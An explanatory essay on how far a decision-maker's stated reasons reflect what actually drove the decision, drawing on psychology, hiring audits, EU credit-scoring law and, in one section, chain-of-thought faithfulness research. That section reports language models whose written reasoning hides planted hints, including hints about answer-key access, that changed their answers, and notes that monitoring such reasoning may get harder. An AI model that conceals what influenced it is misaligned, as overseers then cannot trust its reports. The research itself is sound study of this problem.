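One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities therefore takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. Let X be the grounds of the decision, M the doctor's report, and Y what the registrar concludes from it. If M is her only source of information about X, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M)

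where I(X; M) is the number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about X, on average. This is the data-processing inequality. In words, she cannot learn more about the grounds of the decision from the report than the report contains. She can think about it as cleverly as she likes, but that won't restore what he left out.

Suppose the doctor's rule has 20 cues and gives each a weight from −4 to 4, never zero. If the registrar considers the weights independent and all eight values equally likely, she needs 3 bits per cue, or 60 bits for the whole rule. The doctor names three cues and tells her whether each counts for or against referral. There are 1140 ways to choose three cues from 20, so identifying them takes about 10 bits, and the three directions take another 3. His message therefore gives her at most about 13 bits. She is still at least about 47 bits short, which is equivalent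 to choosing among more than 100 trillion equally likely rules.

She may learn less than 13 bits. If he names three cues without regard to their weights, she learns only their directions, which is 3 bits. If she knows that he picked them from among his strongest cues, she learns about 10 bits, because she can also infer how much they matter. Even a long list tells her nothing about his rule if he made it up afterwards and it is unrelated to the rule.

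The inequality limits what she can learn from the report, but she may already know a lot. If every doctor in the district learnt one of 16 rules from one of 16 consultants, the registrar can convey all 20 of his weights by naming his consultant, which takes 4 bits. The name works like a reference to a codebook, so it is useless to anyone who hasn't learnt the rules. It can also mislead someone who has, because if the consultant changed his rule after training the registrar, she will confidently reconstruct the wrong one.

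How much the registrar needs to know about the doctor's reasons depends on what she wants to do. "She looks ill" may be enough for deciding whether to see the girl before the other patients. To predict the doctor's next referrals, the registrar needs to know more. If each sign occurs in half of all children, independently of the others, and he refers those whose total score is above average, a registrar who knows only the three signs he weighs most heavily will predict about 70% of his decisions, against 50% by guessing. If she wants to know whether a family's address affects his decisions, knowing those three signs probably won't help at all. The weight he gives to the address takes only 3 bits to state, so a very short report could answer her question, if she asks and he knows the answer.

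All this assumes that the doctor's judgement stays the same while he describes it. Psychologists have tested whether putting something into words changes what people remember or prefer.

### Describing a face

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a face became worse at recognising it, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Participants watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

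Later experiments suggested a smaller effect. A meta-analysis in 2001 put it at about 12 points, and some of the studies it covered found no effect or the opposite one. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories. People watched the original 44-second video, spent five minutes describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, did a crossword for 20 minutes, and then looked for him among eight faces. The organisers had meant to put the crossword before the writing, as in the best-known of the original experiments. When one of the laboratories noticed the mistake, 22 of them ran the study again in the intended order. The mistake was a useful one, because it showed how much the timing matters:

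| Order after the video | Laboratories | Change in correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, crossword, line-up | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Crossword, description, line-up | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

When people did the crossword before describing the robber, all 22 laboratories found that the description made them worse at identifying him. The effect was too small for any single laboratory to establish when the description came first.

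Moving the crossword changed both the delay before the description and the delay after it, so we can't tell which of them matters. The difference is important to police because witnesses seldom see a line-up within minutes of describing a suspect, but they also seldom describe him immediately after the crime. The results also cover only White participants looking at a White robber, because researchers think the effect is weaker for faces of another race.

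Describing the robber may also have made people more cautious without damaging their memory. When they made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to say that the robber was not there, rather than pick the wrong man. He was always there, so caution could only reduce the number of correct answers.

By a rough calculation, caution could explain all of the smaller effect but only part of the larger one. The calculation assumes that without a description 50% of people pick the robber, 30% pick someone else and 20% pick nobody, and that describing him leads the same proportion of each of the first two groups to pick nobody instead. For the smaller effect, a 4-point loss of accuracy would then reduce wrong picks as a share of all errors by about 9 points, and the observed fall was 11.5. For the larger effect, a 16-point loss would reduce that share by about 29 points, but the observed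 fall was only 15.5. Alogna and colleagues suggest using some line-ups without the robber to test whether caution is the explanation.

The doctor on the telephone has already made his decision and does not have to pick the girl out of a line-up. Describing her appearance would affect his decision only if he had to do it before deciding, as the tasters did in another experiment.

### Explaining a taste

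Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The rankings of the students who explained their tastes had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.55 for the other group, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in the MIT Press Reader from a book by Ben Newell and David Shanks. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion, as did those who evaluated every attribute of every course.

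Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. A student might like a jam for a combination of qualities he cannot name, write that he likes it because it is chunky, and then rate all five jams by how chunky they are. In effect, he replaces his own rule with the compressed version he wrote down. Evaluating many attributes instead makes the options seem more alike.

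Newell and Shanks doubt that the experiment shows the dangers of thinking. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had given, so they seem to have known what they were basing them on, although they may only have wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, and may have forgotten or confused the tastes. In an early version, five students explained each jam straight after tasting it, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but five people are too few to tell us much.

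Expert opinion may also be the wrong standard, since a student who likes runny jam is not making a mistake if the experts prefer it firm. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude is not in itself a sign of harm, and that the new attitude might be better informed. They still suspect it is often worse, because they assume people left to themselves usually form satisfactory preferences.

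Nalini Ambady found a similar effect with a better control. She had shown earlier that people who watched 10-second clips of college teachers could judge them much as their students did after a semester. In a later experiment, some people spent a minute after each clip listing reasons for their rating, and their ratings were much less accurate. People who waited a minute without giving reasons did about as well as those who simply gave a rating, and so did people who counted backwards in nines while they watched. So giving reasons, rather than the delay, made the ratings less accurate.

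Some psychologists went further and claimed that people make complex decisions better when they don't consciously think about them. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues gave people a jumble of facts about four imaginary cars. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, against 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the choice. Many other researchers could not reproduce this result. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had been thinking about the choice. The review *Wait! Just Let Me Not Think About That for a Minute* concludes that complex tasks appear to require explicit thought.

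The evidence therefore supports only the claim that giving reasons can spoil a quick impression of a taste or a person, at least for people who have no practised vocabulary for describing it. Newell and Shanks know of very few studies in which giving reasons made people's choices objectively worse, rather than just different from someone else's.

### The dispute over legibility

Legibility is how easily others can follow, check and dispute a piece of reasoning. In *Limits to Legibility* (2022), Jan Kulveit argues that demanding too much legibility can make people reason worse.

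Kulveit's main comparison is with AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go. AlphaGo works partly by tree search, following possible moves and replies several steps ahead, which a person can read as a series of board positions. It also uses a neural network to estimate how promising each position is. These estimates reflect a huge number of past games, and it is extremely hard to explain how they depend on any particular game. An account of AlphaGo's reasons could therefore include some of its search but not the more important part, which is the basis for the network's estimates. Kulveit thinks human experts are in the same position, because their explicit reasoning rests on trained judgements that they experience only as feelings.

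An expert who has reached a conclusion in this way may then think of a presentable argument for it. If someone refutes the argument, he still believes the conclusion, because his belief never depended on the argument. AlphaGo could do something similar by searching for a few lines of play that agree with its network's estimate. These might convince an onlooker, but the onlooker would still have only a superficial understanding of why the program chose the move. Checking whether someone keeps a belief after the argument for it is refuted can help show what the belief is based on, though it does not distinguish good intuition from stubbornness.

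Kulveit sees three risks in a strong demand for explicit reasons. People may invent more arguments to cover judgements they cannot explain. They may also make worse decisions, as a Go master would if he played only the moves he could best justify. And they may give up a sound judgement because someone has refuted the poor argument they offered for it.

He illustrates the last risk with an invented conversation. B feels that teaching an acquaintance a system for organising his work would be a mistake. When A asks why, B mentions some Twitter threads about research on similar methods. A says the studies are weak, and B gives in. But B's feeling came from meeting about a hundred people on courses, so the weakness of the studies should not have changed his mind.

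The three risks are not equally well supported. Research on confabulation shows that people readily invent reasons, but the participants did so after one polite question from a stranger, so it is unclear how much a stronger demand would add. The experiments with jams and teachers give some support to the second risk. Kulveit's only evidence for the third is the conversation, and this risk fits poorly with his observation that people keep their conclusion when its argument fails. Perhaps some people keep it and others give in like B, but then it matters how many do each.

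Kulveit was replying to people who want reasoning to be more legible, and their case starts with how this helps the listener. If the doctor says that the girl takes 41 breaths a minute, and that the World Health Organization counts 40 or more as fast at her age, the registrar can count again, look up the threshold, or ask whether the girl had been crying. She can also accept the number but doubt that one breath over the threshold means much. If he says only that the girl looks ill, the registrar can believe him or not, but to argue with him she would have to guess every reason he might have and answer them all.

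On this view, being easy to argue with is a virtue even in someone who is wrong, because others can find the mistake. Early in the covid pandemic, health authorities denied that the virus was airborne, arguing that the particles carrying it were larger than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They did not say where this limit came from. A researcher had to work hard to trace it, probably to studies of tuberculosis, whose bacteria have to get deeper into the lungs than most germs do. If the authorities had named their source, critics could have spotted the problem much sooner.

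People who explain themselves clearly attract more criticism than people who stay vague, which gives everyone a reason to be vague unless others value clarity. Someone who is excused from giving reasons can point to his record when he has no argument, then insist that people answer his arguments when his record is poor.

People who don't explain their judgements can also miss their own errors. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl blamed this partly on the clinicians' habit of forgetting how common each outcome was. A colleague could spot that mistake in a written argument but not in a feeling about a patient.

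Both sides have a point, partly because they mean different kinds of reason. The girl's breathing rate is easy to check and supports the referral, though it did not influence the doctor. If the registrar accepts only reasons like that, the doctor will learn to supply them, and she will know less about how he decides. The case for legibility is strongest for reasons that justify a decision, while Kulveit's worries apply mainly to reports of what led someone to make it. The registrar could ask the doctor separately what she can check for herself and what made him decide, and accept "I don't know" as an answer to the second question.

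The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Kulveit thinks that society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning and that some people should specialise in it. Defenders of legibility admit that it takes time and can make people abandon a promising idea before anyone has worked it out. They also accept a gut feeling as a reason, as long as the speaker says it is a gut feeling.

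### When does an intuition deserve trust?

Kulveit proposes that people who cannot explain an intuition describe the experience behind it and how reliable similar intuitions have been. In his improved version of the conversation, B says that his feeling probably comes from the hundred people he has met, and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time.

Whether that should satisfy A depends on the conditions in which B learnt. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition is worth trusting. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, and Klein had spent much of his studying experts who get them right, but to their surprise they mostly agreed. They concluded that it depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn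 its regularities, and that the person's confidence is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

Klein's example is fire crew commanders, whom he and his colleagues expected to compare two options at a time. The commanders usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and changed or replaced it if they foresaw a problem. They could work this way because they had learned from more than ten years of real and simulated fires how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses. Fires follow physical regularities, and a commander often finds out within minutes whether he was right.

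As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and interviews, and felt that he knew how well each one would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about the next candidate, and later called this the illusion of validity.

Kahneman could have given an account of his experience that was impressive by Kulveit's standard but would have misled anyone who relied on it. They could have learned of the mistake only from the school's figures. The remedy therefore depends mostly on the track record. Experience adds weight to a person's judgement when he has regularly found out how his earlier judgements turned out, so A should ask B whether he kept in touch with those hundred people.

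Being right "more than half the time" is not much of a track record, though. If 60% of people give up any such system within a few months, someone could be right 60% of the time by predicting failure for everyone. An intuition can also be useful even if it is usually wrong. The Flemish doctors' gut feelings were mostly false alarms, but the children who prompted them were at much higher risk than the others. B needs to say how often the bad outcome happens when he has the feeling and when he doesn't.

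He also needs enough cases. If he was right in seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for his true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If he is counting from memory, he may have forgotten some failures.

The girl's doctor would struggle to provide such a record. At the Flemish rate of about 1 in 560, a doctor who sees ten apparently mild cases a week will send home a child with a serious infection about once a year, and may never hear about it. Doctors may therefore learn less about these children from years in practice than one would expect, which would help explain why senior doctors in Flanders did no better than junior ones.

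Even a good record can conceal a bias. Suppose the doctor relies partly on pallor, which is harder to see on dark skin, and recognises 90% of seriously ill children with light skin but only 50% of those with dark skin. If one seriously ill child in ten has dark skin, his overall rate is 86%. A registrar who heard only that figure would trust his judgement equally for every child. If he told her he looks for pallor, she might see the problem without any figures.

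Kulveit mainly applies his argument to the debate over how to make advanced AI safe, where he thinks some of the central disagreements come down to intuition. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have each thought about the subject for more than a decade, and they often give different weight to the same arguments. Kulveit compares a newcomer to a Go novice watching two masters disagree about a position, except that the newcomer cannot ask them to play it out. The novice also knows that the masters have won games, whereas nobody has a comparable record of being right about how AI far more advanced than today's will turn out. The newcomer can get some help from looking at how Christiano's and Yudkowsky's earlier arguments and predictions have fared. Otherwise their years of experience give her little reason to prefer either intuition, and she has to rely more on their stated arguments, even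 if those are not what convinced them.

When people do learn in good conditions, others can sometimes help put their intuitions into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them about particular babies and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the cues became the basis of a training programme. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had to justify her alarm on the spot, using the signs in a general textbook, might have talked herself out of it.

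## How can decisions be checked when the agent's account is incomplete?

A hospital has to act on a nurse's alarm long before anyone has put into words the cues she noticed. It can still check whether the facts justify her decision and whether the reasons she stated produced it.

These are separate audits and need different evidence. The registrar can do the first without the doctor's help. Even if he told her only that the girl looked ill, she can examine the girl, order an X-ray and find that the referral was right. The second audit tests the doctor's account, so he must have given one. It usually needs other cases too, because nothing the registrar learns about this girl will show what the doctor would have done if the girl's eyes had been wide open.

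Decisions can pass an audit that checks each one separately and fail an audit that compares them. Suppose a firm asks for two years' experience, and 40 applicants lack it, 20 of them Black and 20 white. The firm rejects all 20 Black applicants and eight of the white ones, citing lack of experience each time. The stated reason is always true, and it is a good reason to reject someone. An auditor who reads the 28 files one at a time will find 28 justified decisions. She has to look at the 12 white applicants whom the firm let through despite their lack of experience to see that the stated reason doesn't explain who got rejected.

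An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a good decision, such as the girl's referral, because its stated reason was false.

### What a duty to give reasons secures

Judges publish their reasons, and appeal courts mostly check whether the law and the facts support the ruling, not what went through the judge's mind. The legal realists, a group of mainly American lawyers in the early twentieth century, doubted that published reasons explain what judges do. Schauer (2008) wrote that sophisticated lawyers of his day tended to agree with the realists and to regard the authorities cited in an opinion as little more than decoration.

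Suppose a judge decides a case the way the realists describe. She feels sorry for a tenant, decides that he can stay in his flat, and then looks for a rule that allows it. She finds that the landlord gave 20 days' notice when the law requires 30. In an earlier article, *Giving Reasons* (1995), Frederick Schauer explained why a published reason like hers still matters. A reason is more general than the decision it supports. By ruling that the tenant can stay because the notice was too short, the judge commits herself to the same result for the next tenant who gets 20 days' notice, including one she dislikes. She can depart from that commitment on strong enough grounds, but she will have to say what makes the second case different.

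The commitment does not depend on what led her to the decision. Other landlords can read the ruling and give 30 days' notice, and this landlord can appeal on the ground that the law requires only 14. Schauer's point also helps explain why some decision-makers give no reasons, since a stated reason would commit them in cases they have not yet considered. A jury returns its verdict without reasons, and the US Supreme Court usually does not explain why it refuses to hear a case.

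A duty to give reasons constrains decisions less when there are many reasons to choose from. A judge with five suitable rules can pick whichever one fits her sympathies in each case, and every opinion may still be sound. Someone must also hold agents to the reasons they give. If the doctor writes "fast breathing" in the girl's file, it will bind him only if a colleague compares his files. If a colleague does, the doctor may start to refer every child who breathes fast. Fast breathing would then be a true reason for his later referrals, even though it was not for his earlier ones. He would be more predictable, but he might also become worse at judging which children are sick.

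Some laws require the second audit. US federal law forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of their race, so a firm can break the law even if it could have justified each rejection. The firm's explanation is weak evidence, because the firm has an interest in denying discrimination and its managers may not know what influenced them. Official guidance therefore allows investigators to infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment.

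### Changing the name on a job application

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes one factor, holds the rest fixed, and sees whether the decision changes. Researchers can't change a real applicant's race, so they invent applicants. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 invented applications to 108 of the biggest companies in the United States.

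They sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, all in different counties, and aimed to send four pairs of applications to each vacancy. In each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one application and a distinctively white name to the other. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with it were of one race. Age, sex, schools and past jobs also varied at random. The researchers then recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

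The two applications in a pair therefore differed in more than the name. If an employer called one applicant and not the other, the reason might have been a difference in their past jobs, or luck. Over thousands of pairs these other differences even out, because they were assigned at random.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Adjusted for the other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the rate for Black names. Contact rates did not differ significantly between first names of the same race and sex, which suggests that employers were responding to race rather than to something else about particular names.

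The average does not show how widely the companies differed. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who pooled the results from all the companies would have concluded that sex made no difference.

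It is much harder to show that one particular company discriminates. A company in the study received up to 1000 applications, about 500 with each kind of name. If employers respond to 24% of applications, and each response is independent of the others, the margin of error for the gap is about 5.3 points either way, more than twice the average gap. Comparing applications to the same vacancy narrows the margin somewhat. Kline and colleagues used the results from all the companies to estimate how common discrimination was, then used that estimate to help judge each company. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expect at least 22 of these identifications to be correct. Even for these companies, the results don't show whether a particular applicant got no response because of her name.

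A counterfactual test covers only the factors that the auditor thought to vary. Kline and colleagues began to vary signs of sexual orientation and gender identity in the second of their five rounds, after the Supreme Court had ruled that federal law covers both, so their first round could not have detected discrimination on those grounds. The later rounds found no significant effect, though they measured it less precisely than the effect of race. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the study, reports no significant differences by education or politics either. A company that showed no bias in any of these tests might still turn people away for a stammer on the telephone. Kline and colleagues also point out that such a study can miss bias at later stages of hiring, or against applicants with qualifications outside the range it used.

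Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose an employer rejects everyone who is over 40 or has no degree. He would reject a 50-year-old without a degree, and he would still reject her if she were 30 or if she had a degree. Neither change alone affects the decision, even though her age and lack of a degree are the only reasons for it. An auditor who varies both factors independently, as this study did, will find both effects, because some of the applicants over 40 will have degrees.

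### What other checks miss

Three other checks need no invented applicants, but each has its own blind spot:

| Check | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a model | Finds the weights that best predict past decisions | Factors that nobody recorded |
| Predicting from the account | Gives the account to someone else and scores her predictions of new decisions | A false reason that usually occurs with the true one |
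| Scoring outcomes | Compares decisions with what happened later | What would have happened after the opposite decision |

Fitting a model to past decisions, as in policy capturing, takes little work when good records exist. But if the firm's files contain addresses and not race, the model may give a large weight to address when the managers were responding to race. An auditor can still use the result to decide which factors to vary in a counterfactual test.

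Predicting new decisions tests whether an account is useful to the person who hears it. Suppose the doctor sees 100 children, 20 of whom have half-closed eyelids, and refers exactly those 20. He says that he refers children who breathe fast. Twenty of the children do, and 16 of these also have half-closed eyelids. If the registrar believes him, she will predict 92 of his 100 decisions correctly. She could have got 80 right by predicting that he would refer nobody, so his account, though false, gives her 12 more correct predictions.

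She can expose it by choosing children who show only one of the two signs. Her predictions will be wrong for every child who breathes fast with wide-open eyes. But a poor score does not prove that an account is false. "I refer the ones who look ill" may be true, but it will not help a registrar who can't tell which children look ill.

Outcomes matter most to the people affected, but an auditor often cannot see what would have happened under the opposite decision. Suppose a lender accepts 800 of 1000 applicants, and 40 of the 800 fail to repay. The 5% failure rate looks good, but it would be the same even if 190 of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could estimate how many would have repaid by accepting 20 of them at random. A hospital could not run a similar test by sending home, at random, children whom a doctor wanted to admit. Good outcomes also do not show which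 factors produced the decisions, so an auditor still has to check those separately.

### Planted hints and language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers can easily take this text for a report of what led to the answer. Researchers test whether it is one by adding a factor to the question, checking whether the factor changes the answer, and then looking for it in the text.

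Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that such features systematically changed the models' answers and that the explanations never mentioned them. Similarly, the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings did not mention position. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models' explanations as rationalisations of answers that came from superficial cues.

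In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning disclosed this in less than 2% of cases. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

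Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which favoured the same wrong answer. One hint attributed this answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer. There were 10,276 such cases for the five hints that consisted of added text.

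He then measured faithfulness in two ways. In the first, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, he searched for telltale words such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three other models judged the remaining cases.

| Model | Faithful, according to keywords and panel | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Difference in points |
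|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | 30.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% | 23.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% | 18.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% | 12.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% | 10.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | 7.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% | 6.5 |
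| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | −2.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% | −9.1 |

The rate depends heavily on the method. For the hint about the professor, it was 54% by the first method and 97% by the second. A model can write that a professor favours option B and then argue for B on other grounds, just as the doctor might mention that the mother was worried and then attribute the referral to fast breathing. A keyword search counts that mention as an acknowledgement. But a faithful report has to name the factor as one that made the difference, so the stricter method seems to be a better test of faithfulness.

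Even the stricter figures may be too low. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, in which case they have no influence to report. Young's sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in 5976 runs. If these were all due to chance, chance might have produced as many switches for the hint about an earlier conversation, which had the lowest acknowledgement rate, at 35.5% of 650 cases. Removing 186 of those cases would raise the rate to about 50%. The same correction for the hint about unauthorised access, which influenced 3232 answers, would raise its rate only from 79% to 84%. So chance might explain part of the difference between the hints, but probably not most of it.

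DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed between the studies. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

Checking a decision also depends on whether the user can see the model's reasoning, because final answers often leave out the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the instructions asked the models to select one option, so the answers may have omitted the hint simply because they were short.

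All these studies cover models from early 2026 or earlier, and researchers worry that the written reasoning of newer models is becoming harder to monitor.

#### Tests without a planted hint

Planted hints have the same main limit as the job applications, because the researcher has to think of the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids this by looking for contradictions in a model's answers to ordinary questions. A researcher might ask a model whether one river is longer than another, and separately ask the reverse. If the model answers yes both times and supports each answer with a different argument, the arguments probably did not decide the answers. The researcher can discover this without knowing what did decide them. The study found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

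Researchers can also tamper with the reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied with the task. If the answer survives a serious mistake in the reasoning, the model may not have needed that reasoning to reach it. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank have objected that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

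### Can a model report its own weights?

A model that leaves a factor out of its account of a decision might still be able to report it if asked. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth, who was buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100. Each character chose the option with the higher weighted total.

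The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. They asked in separate conversations, so the models could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices. The reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the estimated weights for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learnt from the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what a typical flat buyer would want.

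Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the weights of half the characters correctly. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for characters without planted weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This result is more useful because, in practice, auditors want to know weights that nobody planted.

Plunkett and colleagues compare these figures with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The measures differ slightly, because the human figure averages the correlation within each person, while the models' figures pool the attributes of all 100 characters. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may have taught the models to describe him correctly as a side effect. If so, later training might change the choices without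 changing the descriptions, and an auditor who had confirmed the reports would have to test them again after that training.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Like the people Nisbett and Wilson describe, a language model can base its explanation on a general theory rather than on what it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at roughly 92, while another determines that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

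That explanation passes the first audit, because the school method does give 95, but it fails the second. Anthropic suggests that the model learnt to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations and separately learnt to do it.

An auditor can test a model far more thoroughly than she can test a doctor. If the registrar shows the doctor the same girl twice, he will remember her. The registrar could edit a film of the girl so that her eyes were open and show each version to different doctors, but that would only reveal how the girl's eyes affect doctors in general. With a model, an auditor can ask the same question again with one sentence removed, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt. This is also cheap. Young made 41,832 runs and paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge all 10,276 influenced cases. Repeated runs can still differ in other ways, because answers can vary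 by chance and a company may update its model between runs.

Researchers can also test a model's reasoning by changing its internal state, with a precision that isn't possible for a doctor's thoughts about pneumonia. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first represents Texas and then answers Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This counterfactual test shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

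Anthropic says that these methods capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short and simple prompts, and that a researcher needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. If she finds no sign of a factor, it may still be in the part the methods did not capture. Inspection is therefore better at showing that a stated reason is false than at showing that an explanation is complete.

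### A refused phone contract

The second audit has become a legal question in Europe. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the judgment, published by the online law library BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including her score, showed very good credit standing. Yet the assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month, so the Vienna court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's account was untrue.

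An expert appointed by that court said that CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, and the value she had received for each factor. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the explanation. The court reasoned that if people could not verify what companies told them, companies could give them false information and the right would be worthless.

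In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case, C-203/22. Its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A plausible justification that played no part in the score would not meet this standard. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

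That is a counterfactual test, which the company runs on its own system. CK would benefit from learning that a different address would have got her the contract. But if her age and her address were each enough for a refusal, the company could truthfully say that changing either one alone would have made no difference.

If the company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see. National law cannot exclude her right whenever a trade secret is involved. An authority that has the formula and CK's data could also calculate her score and check whether it matches the company's.

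### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

If a clerk had read CK's file and refused her, the provision on automated decisions would not have applied. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, since human decisions are opaque too. A judge explains a ruling by giving her reasons, and she isn't expected to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for machines.

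Research on confabulation suggests that people's stated reasons are often not what moved them. This supports the claim that human decisions are opaque, but it does not settle whether we should remove the difference in standards by asking less of machines or more of people.

Others defend the higher standard for algorithms. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that some situations do require more transparency from algorithms, using automated transport as an example. Jocelyn Maclure argued in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021) that the limits of human minds do not excuse organisations from explaining and justifying the decisions they automate.

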